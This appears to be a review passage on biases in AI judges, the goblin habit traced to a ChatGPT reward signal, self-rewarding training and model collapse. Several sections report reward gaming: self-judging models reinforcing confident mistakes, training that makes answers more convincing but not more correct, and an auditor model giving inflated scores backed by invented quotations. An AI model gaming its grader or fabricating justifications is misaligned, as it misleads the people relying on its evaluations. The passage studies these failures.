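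If style carries the bias, removing the style should reduce it. Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the students' answers before judging without changing their content. Neutralising the style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising the formatting cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes reduced it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. *Beyond the Surface* reports a similar partial reduction in self-preference. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in one "attractive" style, Llama 3.1 8B's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. These experiments changed the answers but not the training data, so they can't show whether cleaning the data would stop a student from learning the style.

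Li and colleagues also tried several remedies on pairs of answers with human labels. They measured bias as the share of cases in which the judge wrongly chose the favoured model's answer minus the share in which it wrongly rejected it. The figure was 17.8 without any remedy, 18.3 when the judge was told to be impartial, 18.7 with paraphrasing, and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Contextual calibration worked best, reducing it to 7.3. This method estimates the judge's bias on a separate set of similar examples and corrects for it. It is unclear how far this result applies to leakage, because the paper describes the pairs inconsistently. In the main text, GPT-4's student wrote one of the answers, but in the appendix, GPT-4's own answers compete with the student's, which would test self-preference.

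### Looking for an unrelated judge

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from another model family, and some researchers now do this by default. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models on custom tasks, cites preference leakage as a reason to combine judges from several developers. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) used judges from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral, none of them from the teacher's or student's family. The judges compared each output with the source article, because comparing it with the teacher's answer would have rewarded imitation.

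Checking results with a second judge can also be falsely reassuring. *User as Code* (2026) repeated its evaluation of seven memory systems with Claude Opus 4.7 instead of Gemini 3 Flash, and the rankings stayed the same. But all seven systems used Gemini 3 Flash to write their answers. Any preference for Gemini's text would have helped them all, so the rankings could have stayed the same even if the first judge was biased.

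A judge's name may not reveal which model's verdicts it was trained on. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Mistral 7B as a judge, once on verdicts by GPT-4 and once on verdicts by GPT-3.5. They tested both judges on pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse answer. On one training set, the judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts chose correctly 18% of the time, compared with 27% for the one trained on GPT-3.5's, although it did slightly better on ordinary comparisons. Both scores are low partly because the test was built to mislead judges, but the difference between them suggests that a judge can acquire a bias toward its teacher's answers. A developer who chose the GPT-4-trained judge to avoid OpenAI's models would still have got some of GPT-4's preferences. Liu and colleagues reduced the bias by using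 a second model, without the same preference, to filter the training verdicts and revise their explanations.

Models without any known connection also behave alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

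Shared errors don't prove shared training text, since many models could make the same mistake independently, but they still matter for judging. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Independent substitutes may therefore be hardest to find for the strongest judges.

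Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and estimated that they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that judges share.

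Choosing a judge based on its relation to the model requires records of where training data came from, and these are often missing. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used AI agents to search papers, code repositories and blogs for the sources of 83 popular training datasets. They found 430 datasets with 971 links between them, most of them poorly documented. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 38% of the questions from a mathematics benchmark because its sources included them, although its makers had not added the benchmark directly. Text from a teacher model can enter a dataset the same way, and this kind of search can't cover the private data used to train most commercial models.

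Good training records can also show how few judges have no tie to a model's training data. For OLMo 2's preference data, GPT-4o scored answers from 20 outside models, so a judge with no tie to that data would have to be unrelated to GPT-4o and to those 20 models.

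## Training on machine-graded output: OpenAI's goblins and self-rewarding models

Companies seldom publish their reward signals or training data, so outsiders can rarely see how a quirk in an automatic score becomes a habit of a commercial model. An exception is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces one odd habit through several generations of ChatGPT's models back to a reward signal.

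### Goblins in ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The models mostly used the words in metaphors, and the increases did not look alarming at the time.

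The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and OpenAI found that they clustered in answers written with "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. For this personality, OpenAI instructed the model to be a "playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per answer in the rest of ChatGPT.

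The instruction explained some of this, but goblins had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited, compared with about half for a reward unaffected by the words.

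This did not explain why goblins also turned up in answers without the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI therefore tracked both kinds of answer over the course of training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if goblins went from 10 to 40 per thousand answers with the instruction, they might have gone from 0.1 to 0.4 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour, and described a loop that could strengthen it:

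1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Some of those answers go into the data for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on them makes the word more likely still.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found four other overused creature words, "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon".

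OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured them and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's request clearly called for it. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, in The Decoder, reproduces the instruction.

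### Reused answers or ordinary generalisation

According to The Decoder, a feedback loop during training spread the habit beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI more cautiously writes that later training "can spread or reinforce" a rewarded habit, especially if a developer reuses the model's outputs as training data.

The audit supports the first part of the story well. The Nerdy reward did favour answers with creature words, but it may not have favoured them because of those words. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing the creature word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test.

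The evidence for the last two steps is thinner. The fine-tuning data contained examples with goblins, so the loop could have contributed. But OpenAI has not published how many of those examples came from rewarded answers, or how a model trained without them would have behaved, so it is unknown how much the loop contributed.

Ordinary generalisation could account for much of the spread. The same weights produce ChatGPT's answers with and without the Nerdy instruction, so training that changes one kind of answer can easily change the other. OpenAI's description suggests that it measured the parallel rise within a single run of reinforcement learning. If so, reused answers can't explain that rise, because fine-tuning on them normally comes before reinforcement learning.

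Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, imitated the incident with two small open models. They fine-tuned each model to say "goblin" in every answer under one system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's request), then measured how often it said the word under other prompts. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but was mostly limited to the training prompt when they used some more unusual ones. After training with a playful prompt, the goblin rate was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than the average under the others.

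Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how close each prompt is to the model's default behaviour. For each prompt, they averaged the model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts and measured the distance from the average without any system prompt. The four trained habits tended to spread less when this distance was greater (a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other). They then trained the model to answer under the playful prompt as it would by default. When they taught it the goblin habit after that, the gap shrank from 62 to 51 points. They didn't feed the model's goblin answers back into its training, so a habit can spread without OpenAI's steps 4 and 5. But these models learned from examples that always contained the word, while ChatGPT's models learned from a reward that only tended to favour it.

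Reusing model output as training data may preserve a habit more than it strengthens it. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small models a trait such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on their output, and repeated this for many rounds. The trait usually held steady or faded. When the training data was free-form documents, it grew by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs. If large models behave the same way, goblins in the fine-tuning data could have preserved the habit in GPT-5.5, but the increase over GPT-5.4 would need another cause. That cause could be the reward, which was probably still in use when GPT-5.5's training began. Comparing later models won't separate the effects of the reward and the data, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data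 together.

OpenAI also doesn't say what kind of grader produced the Nerdy reward. A language model prompted with the personality's description would be an obvious way to score playfulness, but a reward model trained on human preferences could also do it. The incident is therefore a well-documented case of an automatic score shaping a product's style, but that score may or may not have come from an AI judge.

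### Why a word was easier to trace

The goblins did not lower any test score or disturb any training metric. OpenAI could trace them because a program can count a word. "Goblin" was also rare to begin with, so an increase stood out, and OpenAI could compare the rewards for training answers that contained the word with the rewards for those that didn't.

A habit of reasoning or tone can't be found by searching for a word. To find out whether a reward favours overconfident answers, a developer has to define overconfidence and then label thousands of answers, probably with a language model that may favour overconfidence too. The developer would need the same labels to remove the habit from the training data. Even searching for words takes some judgment, since most of the uses of "frog" that OpenAI found were legitimate.

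It also helped that nobody thought goblins made the answers better. A warmer tone or a longer explanation sometimes improves an answer, so a reward that favours either can look as if it is working. OpenAI's account explains the goblins but not the overfamiliar tone that prompted the original complaints.

### Models that grade themselves

In self-rewarding training, one model both writes the answers and grades them, so the source of the score is known. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), using Llama 2 70B, which is now several generations old. They hoped to get past the limits of human feedback by letting the model improve at grading as it improved at writing.

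They started with human data. The model learned to answer from 3,200 human-written examples, and to grade from 1,630 evaluations that a model had written and the researchers had kept only where the scores matched human rankings. After that, each round had four steps:

1. **Generate.** A separate, fixed model writes new requests, and the model in training writes four answers to each.
2. **Score.** The same model grades each answer from 0 to 5, three times, and the scores are averaged.
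3. **Form pairs.** The highest-scoring answer becomes "chosen" and the lowest "rejected". Ties drop out.
4. **Train.** Direct preference optimisation shifts the model towards the chosen answers, and the new model starts the next round.

Under the grading prompt, an answer earned the fourth of five points if it was comprehensive, well organised and "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so the researchers themselves wrote a preference for assistant-style text into the reward.

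GPT-4 then compared the model's answers after each round with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval. The last column shows how often the model, acting as a judge, ranked two answers the same way people had.

| Round | Win rate | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human seed data only) | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| 2 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

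The win rate doubled, but the answers became 2.3 times as long, and GPT-4 as a judge is known to favour long answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up using a related method, shows how much length can matter. When its researchers switched off a mechanism that kept answers short during training, the answers grew longer and the ordinary win rate rose, but the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this bias, fell.

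Length probably doesn't explain all of the gain in the original study. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written them. They preferred answers from the later rounds to those from a model trained only on the human examples, by growing margins. But 50 requests is a small sample, and people can favour long answers too. Between the first round and the third, accuracy fell by 1.7 to 4.4 points on four of five tests with fixed answers and stayed level on the fifth.

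Most of the self-rewarding model's improvement as a grader came from examples filtered by human rankings, not from self-training. Before training on any grading examples, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. The filtered examples raised this by 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-training added 3.0 more.

The method had several outside checks: the human seed data, Anthropic's Claude 2, which helped decide when to stop each round, and GPT-4 and the researchers themselves, who judged the results at the end. None of these checks corrected the scores used to form the training pairs. Each round also continued from the previous round's model, the condition under which traits grew reliably in Roe and colleagues' experiments. When they used preference tuning and always treated the newest model's answers as better, a trait could strengthen each round until it reached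 an extreme. The growth mostly disappeared when they restarted each round from the original model. Yuan and colleagues stopped after three rounds and left open whether the model would eventually learn to exploit its own grading.

### Confident mistakes

Later work tested self-rewarding on mathematics, where researchers can check the rewards against the right answers. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* that this training over-rewards mistakes the model is confident about.

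In one common version, the model answers a problem several times and treats its most frequent answer as correct. Suppose that it answers 16 times, giving 12 in ten cases, 15 in four and something else in two. If 12 is right, all 16 rewards are correct. If 15 is right, the rule rewards ten wrong answers and gives nothing to four right ones, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. In general, when the majority is wrong, the share of wrong rewards is

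pₘ + pₜ,

where pₘ is the majority answer's share and pₜ the right answer's. Training then makes 12 more frequent, which raises pₘ and strengthens the same mistake in the next round. A softer rule gives each answer a reward equal to its share, so 12 gets 0.625 and 15 gets 0.25. In this example, the average error falls from 0.875 to about 0.59, but the wrong answer still earns more than the right one.

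Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted rewards to see which errors do the most damage. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. In ordinary self-rewarding runs, the errors shifted towards rewarding wrong answers.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 competition problems with different sources of reward. The table gives the model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests and the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts.

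| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model as its own judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Its most frequent answer | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Two models combined | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Training the model on its own judgments cut its accuracy almost in half. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a related failure when models answer without step-by-step reasoning. Training raised the judge's pass rate from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%.

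The fourth row shows Tan and colleagues' remedy. Two models train on different problems but pool their answers, and the reward depends on how far they agree, so a mistake that only one of them makes with confidence earns less. The method came within 1.4 points of training with an answer key. However, the number of problems the model solved at least once (last column) fell slightly after training, so the model had become more consistent without extending the range of problems it could solve. That number fell further with the other self-rewarding methods in the study.

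This method's only outside check during training is the disagreement between the two models. Because the researchers merge the models at the end, both must have the same design, so they may share mistakes that pooling can't expose. The ranking of rewards in the table fits a pattern in Chen and colleagues' survey. They order checks from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work. They observe that demonstrated improvements get weaker further down the list, and name self-confirming loops as a typical failure near the bottom.

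### A judge trained on its own audits

Most of these experiments train the writer, but *RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge. The judge reads an answer and a list of criteria, explains its reasoning, and marks each criterion YES or NO. A copy of the judge then audits the explanation and gives it a score from 0 to 4, which is the only reward. For example, if the judge marks "says what to do instead" YES for an answer about stale bread, the auditor checks whether the reasoning supports that verdict. The judge writes eight evaluations of each answer, and training favours those that score above the group's average. After every training step, the auditor receives the judge's new weights.

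In an early version, the auditor also answered YES or NO, and its share of YES answers determined the reward. This failed because both roles used the same weights, so training the judge to say YES more often made the auditor say it more often too. The reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, while the judge's accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% to 73.0%. With the 0-to-4 score, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66 and accuracy from 72.4% to 78.7%.

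Even with that change, the improvement did not last. The table shows how the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, did over 200 training steps. The first two rows use prompts similar to the training data, and the others test whether the judge's skill transfers to different tasks.

| Test of the judge | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria, same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
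| Medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Summaries (correlation with human ratings) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |
| Professional tasks | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |

By step 200, the judge was still improving on the difficult criteria but had declined on everything else, and on three of the tests it was worse than before training. The share of the auditor's scores that were correct had risen from 21.5% to 48.2% by step 130, then fallen to 36.0%. The auditor had begun giving 3 or 4 to mediocre reasoning, and sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score. When all eight evaluations receive nearly the same score, they provide little signal for training.

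Liu and colleagues stop before this point with the help of 100 prompts whose labels people have verified. The labels never enter the reward. They serve to calculate an index,

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3,

where A is the judge's accuracy and e the auditor's average error, scaled from 0 to 1. The auditor's error counts double because training depends on the difference between two scores, and either score can be wrong. At step 130, the index was 0.742. The published figures for step 200 give about 0.70, although the judge's accuracy had risen. A developer who watched only that accuracy would have stopped at step 180, with worse results on the other tasks.

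The decline was much milder in the two other models. Google's Gemma 4 E4B lost about a point or less on most tests after its best step. The larger Qwen3.6-27B kept improving at choosing between two answers, though its training lasted only 75 steps. The evidence that judge and auditor must improve together is also mixed. Replacing the auditor with an untrained copy of the judge almost stopped progress on difficult criteria, but using a fixed 27-billion-parameter auditor produced a judge that was much worse on medical answers and slightly better on summaries and choosing between answers.

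Liu and colleagues also used the judge from step 130 to label preference pairs for training Qwen3.6-27B. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the model's score rose from 80.9% to 81.5%. When the labels came from the same judge before its training, the score fell to 79.0%. The differences are small, but they suggest that improvements and errors in a self-trained judge can both carry over to a model trained on its labels.

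The labels for the 100 verified prompts are not fully independent of AI, because a language model drafted them before people checked them. Dietz and colleagues expect reviewers in this arrangement to rubber-stamp the model's answers. The medical test is more independent because physicians supplied its labels, and the judge's accuracy on it also peaked near step 130.

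## Repeated retraining on what a judge selects

Few experiments with self-rewarding models run for more than a handful of rounds, because each round requires retraining the model. Researchers study longer loops with mathematical models and very small neural networks. In the earliest of these studies, they left out the judge and trained each model on its predecessor's unfiltered output.

### Training on unselected output

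*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts of its training data. In late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

The main cause is chance. Suppose that one text in 1,000 contains a certain dialect word, and that each model trains on 1,000 texts by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those texts contains the word, and if none does, no later model can learn it. Rare items disappear one after another in this way. Models also add errors when they are too simple for the data or when training fits them badly.

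Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation of every passage in the training set, the next model trained on those continuations, and the process repeated for several generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text, where lower is better. When the researchers kept none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later models. When they kept a random 10% of it, perplexity rose only slightly, though these models also trained for twice as long. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline may have been faster because the models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which favours common phrasing.

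But developers rarely throw away their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data in each round with adding to it, using language models with 9 to 125 million parameters trained from scratch on short children's stories. The error on test stories rose when each round's new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to them. A larger training set does not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely new stories still got worse, though more slowly.

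A calculation for linear regression shows why. If each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds a similar amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate instead, those from round i make up 1/i of the training set, and their contribution to the error shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, however many rounds follow.

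Accumulation worked less well in a test with images of faces, where the error still rose, though much more slowly than without it, and details such as glasses disappeared. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that accumulation prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. They also proved that without some of those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast even if the original data stays in the training set. The stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used as real data came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the language models in their tests stayed close to a starting point that was already AI-written.

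### One outside data point

In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) asked how little outside data is enough to prevent collapse. The paper, which appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026, covers exponential families, a class of simple statistical models fully described by a limited set of parameters.

The simplest case has one parameter, such as the share of texts in style A. The model writes M texts, and the share of A among them becomes the next model's parameter. On average the share stays the same, but chance moves it a little in each round. Once it reaches 0% or 100% it cannot move again, so the loop always ends at one of these extremes. If A starts at 70%, there is a 70% chance that all texts end up in style A and a 30% chance that none do.

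Adding one outside text to the M generated texts in every round prevents this, no matter how large M is. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) describes one data point as enough in all cases. The paper makes a narrower claim, that the benefit depends on the model and on where the outside data comes from.

Even without complete collapse, the mix of styles can swing widely. If the outside text comes from a 50–50 mix of two styles, A and B, the paper's long-run formula makes every share of A between 0% and 100% equally likely. With 100 outside texts in each round, the share would stay within 7 points of 50% about 95% of the time. The researchers warn that large neural networks have far more parameters than the theory assumes. According to King's College London, they found similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type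 of neural network, but have not yet tested larger ones.

Chance alone causes change slowly when the training sets are large. In the one-parameter model, it takes a number of rounds comparable to M to reach an extreme. With a million texts generated per round, that is something like a million rounds, whereas a judge with a mild preference can have nearly the same effect in ten rounds.

### What selection does

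Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the effect of curation, or keeping only selected outputs for training. They were considering people who choose the best of several AI-generated images, but the mathematics applies to any judge with fixed preferences.

In each round, the model writes K candidates and the judge picks one. The judge assigns a reward r(x) to each text x and picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(r(x)). The next model then learns to produce each text exactly as often as it appears among the judge's picks.

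Let pₜ(x) be the probability that the model in round t writes x. Any of the K candidates could be x, so the probability that x is the judge's pick is

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × average of [ K·exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + S) ],

where S is the sum of exp(reward) over the other K − 1 candidates. With many candidates, the whole denominator comes close to K × Zₜ, where Zₜ is the average of exp(reward) over everything the model writes. K then cancels out:

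pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × exp(r(x)) / Zₜ.

Each round therefore multiplies the probability of a text by exp(reward), and dividing by Zₜ makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

Suppose a model answers half of all requests in bullet points (style A) and half in plain prose (style B), and the two are equally useful. The judge picks A in 60% of direct comparisons. This corresponds to an exp(reward) of 1.5 for A and 1 for B, because 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 60%. Each round multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5. After five rounds the odds are 7.6 to 1, so the model answers 88% of requests in style A. After ten rounds the odds are 58 to 1, and the share is 98%.

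With only two candidates per choice, A would reach 74% after five rounds and 89% after ten, because the judge's preference has no effect in the many pairs where both texts have the same style. The shift also takes longer when the preference is weaker. A judge that picks A 51% of the time would need about 50 rounds to bring A to 88%.

The average reward can only rise. Each round raises the average of s, where s is exp(reward), by the variance of s divided by its old average. In the example, the average of s starts at 1.25 with a variance of 0.0625, so the first round adds 0.05. After ten rounds, almost everything is in style A, the variance is close to zero, and another round adds only about 0.003. Since the average reward cannot exceed the highest reward any text receives, the increases must shrink to zero, which requires the variance in reward to do the same. The model therefore ends up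 writing only texts that share the highest reward.

Texts with the same reward can still differ from one another. Ferbach and colleagues prove that texts tied for the top reward keep their original proportions to one another. For example, a judge that gives all bulleted answers the same top score would leave the mix of bulleted answers unchanged. But the proof assumes unlimited samples, so in practice the random losses that Shumailov and colleagues describe would still occur.

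The result also connects curation with reinforcement learning. After t rounds of curation, the probability of a text is proportional to p₀(x) × exp(t × r(x)). Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model leads to the same distribution if the penalty's weight β is 1/t. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a β of 0.1, even if the developer only meant to filter a dataset.

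### How human text limits the drift

Suppose some of each round's training data is human text, split equally between the two styles. The table shows the share of style A when the same judge picks from many candidates each time. In the last row, the developer starts with the human text, adds an equal amount of selected text in every round, and keeps all the data from earlier rounds.

| Training data | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Long run |
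|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected text only | 60% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| 10% human text | 59% | 80% | 86% | 87% |
| 25% human text | 58% | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| 50% human text | 55% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Everything kept | 55% | 64% | 69% | 100% |

When half the training text is human, A's share stops rising at 59.3%. At that share, the judge's picks contain 68.6% A and the human text contains 50%, which average to 59.3%. The share settles there from any starting point. If A had already reached 98%, making half the training text human would bring it back to 60% within five rounds.

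A fixed share of human text thus limits the bias but does not remove it, since style A still ends up above the 50% that its usefulness would justify. Accumulating data prevents collapse when nobody selects the data, but here it only slows the drift, because the human share keeps shrinking. A would reach 88% after several hundred rounds. Adding one human text per million does not help against this judge, since style B would settle at about 1.5 texts per million.

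Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the human data if the synthetic share is below 1/K, where K is the number of candidates (25% for four candidates). The limits in the example hold at larger synthetic shares because the two rewards are so close.

They tested the theory on small pictures of ten kinds of object, with an image classifier as the judge. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 pictures and the selection kept 2,500. When the judge rewarded pictures that looked like aeroplanes, the model ended up making almost nothing else. In another test, closer to the situation of an AI judge of writing, the judge rewarded any picture it could classify with confidence, whatever the object. The ten kinds still became more and more unequal in number. A classifier recognises some objects more easily than others, so a reward for confidence isn't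 neutral between them. When two thirds of the training data was real, the kinds stayed roughly equal in number, and the average reward rose for a while and then levelled off.

### A judge that changes with the model

The calculations so far assume that the judge never changes. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let the judge's preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the model's average output after each round. (This β is unrelated to the penalty above.) They meant to model people who come to like what they often see, but the equations could also describe a developer who retrains a judge on the model's text.

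When the judge is fixed, the reward determines which texts win. If the judge changes and there is no real data, any option that starts with a large enough advantage can take over, and the judge then keeps preferring it, so an accident in the early rounds could decide the outcome. Wei and colleagues also prove that a large enough share of real data leads to the same outcome from any starting point.

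In their experiment, which used the same ten kinds of object, a judge that initially preferred aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. A judge that initially preferred cats did the same for cats. When 90% of the pictures were real, the ten kinds stayed nearly equal in both cases.

This experiment hardly tests the new part of the theory. The judge's preference moved only 1% of the way towards the output in each round, so a fixed preference for aeroplanes would have given much the same result. The proof of a single outcome doesn't cover the experiment either, because for the settings used it requires the share of synthetic data to be below about one in ten billion, and the experiment used 10%. Wei and colleagues note that their bounds describe the worst case.

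Their more practical result is that less real data can be enough if it is weighted towards what the developer wants to protect. With a judge that favoured aeroplanes, and with half the training pictures real and split equally between kinds of object, the four kinds the researchers wanted to protect fell to between 6% and 8% each. When they weighted the real data towards those four kinds, all of them stayed above 8% with only a third real data. In the two-style example, the model stays at 50–50 if a quarter of the training data is human text and 80% of that text is in style B. But to choose the right mix, the developer has to know the judge's bias already.

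### A verifier that accepts or rejects

Judges also filter data by accepting or rejecting each item on its own. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied this kind of judge, which they call a verifier, whether or not it can guarantee a correct answer. Their mathematical model is linear regression, in which a model learns parameters θ to predict a number y from inputs x. The verifier has its own belief θ_c about the parameters and accepts a generated pair if

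|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

which means that y must be close to what the verifier expects. A smaller r makes it stricter, and σ_c allows for ordinary noise.

Suppose a model has to learn a single number whose true value is 10, and the verifier, whose own estimate is 10.5, accepts anything from 8.5 to 12.5. A model trained on a few real measurements estimates 12 and generates numbers around that value, with a standard deviation of 1. The accepted numbers average about 11.5, which becomes the next model's estimate. The one after that estimates 11.2, and later estimates approach 10.5. The error falls from 2 to 0.5 and stays there. If the first model had estimated 10.1, the same loop would have increased the error from 0.1 to 0.5, because it would also have ended at 10.5.

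The early gain comes from lower variance. A model trained on little real data has a large random error. The verifier's knowledge removes part of it, but the model also takes on some of the verifier's error. Yi and colleagues prove that the model converges on the verifier's belief if the number of accepted items keeps growing. Stricter filtering speeds up convergence but doesn't change the result. The model converges on the truth only if the verifier is unbiased, and even then one round isn't enough, however much data the model generates.

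A verifier like this moves the model towards the middle of what it accepts. If it expects about a third of a good answer to be in bullets, the model should end up near a third. A judge that always prefers more bullet points pushes the model to the extreme instead. Filtering a dataset for acceptable examples resembles the loop with the verifier, while preference tuning on chosen and rejected answers more closely resembles Ferbach and colleagues' loop.

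Yi and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. Their generator started from 500 real images and trained for 40 rounds on its own output. The verifier was trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and kept the most realistic 10% for each digit. Without the verifier, the images got much worse. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, they improved quickly and then levelled off at a Fréchet Inception Distance of 21.2. This score compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.6. The verifier had seen 120 times as many real images as the generator, so much of the improvement came from knowledge passed from the verifier to the generator. With verifiers trained on fewer images, image quality plateaued early or declined.

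The language test used SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, and a collection of news articles with reference summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, then trained on the 12.5% of its summaries that the verifier scored highest. The verifier was ROUGE-1, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with the reference summary, rather than a language model. The model's scores rose at first and then levelled off, while without filtering they fluctuated around the starting level. Since ROUGE-1 also measured the final result, the experiment could show improvement but not reveal a bias in the verifier.

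### Several models learning from one another

Models also train on text that other developers' models wrote. Two studies examine this, though neither includes a judge. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) finds, in theory and in experiments with language models, that a model can learn things from another's output that its own data lacked, but that the models also become more alike. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for larger networks of models, where exchanging data shrinks the differences between them.

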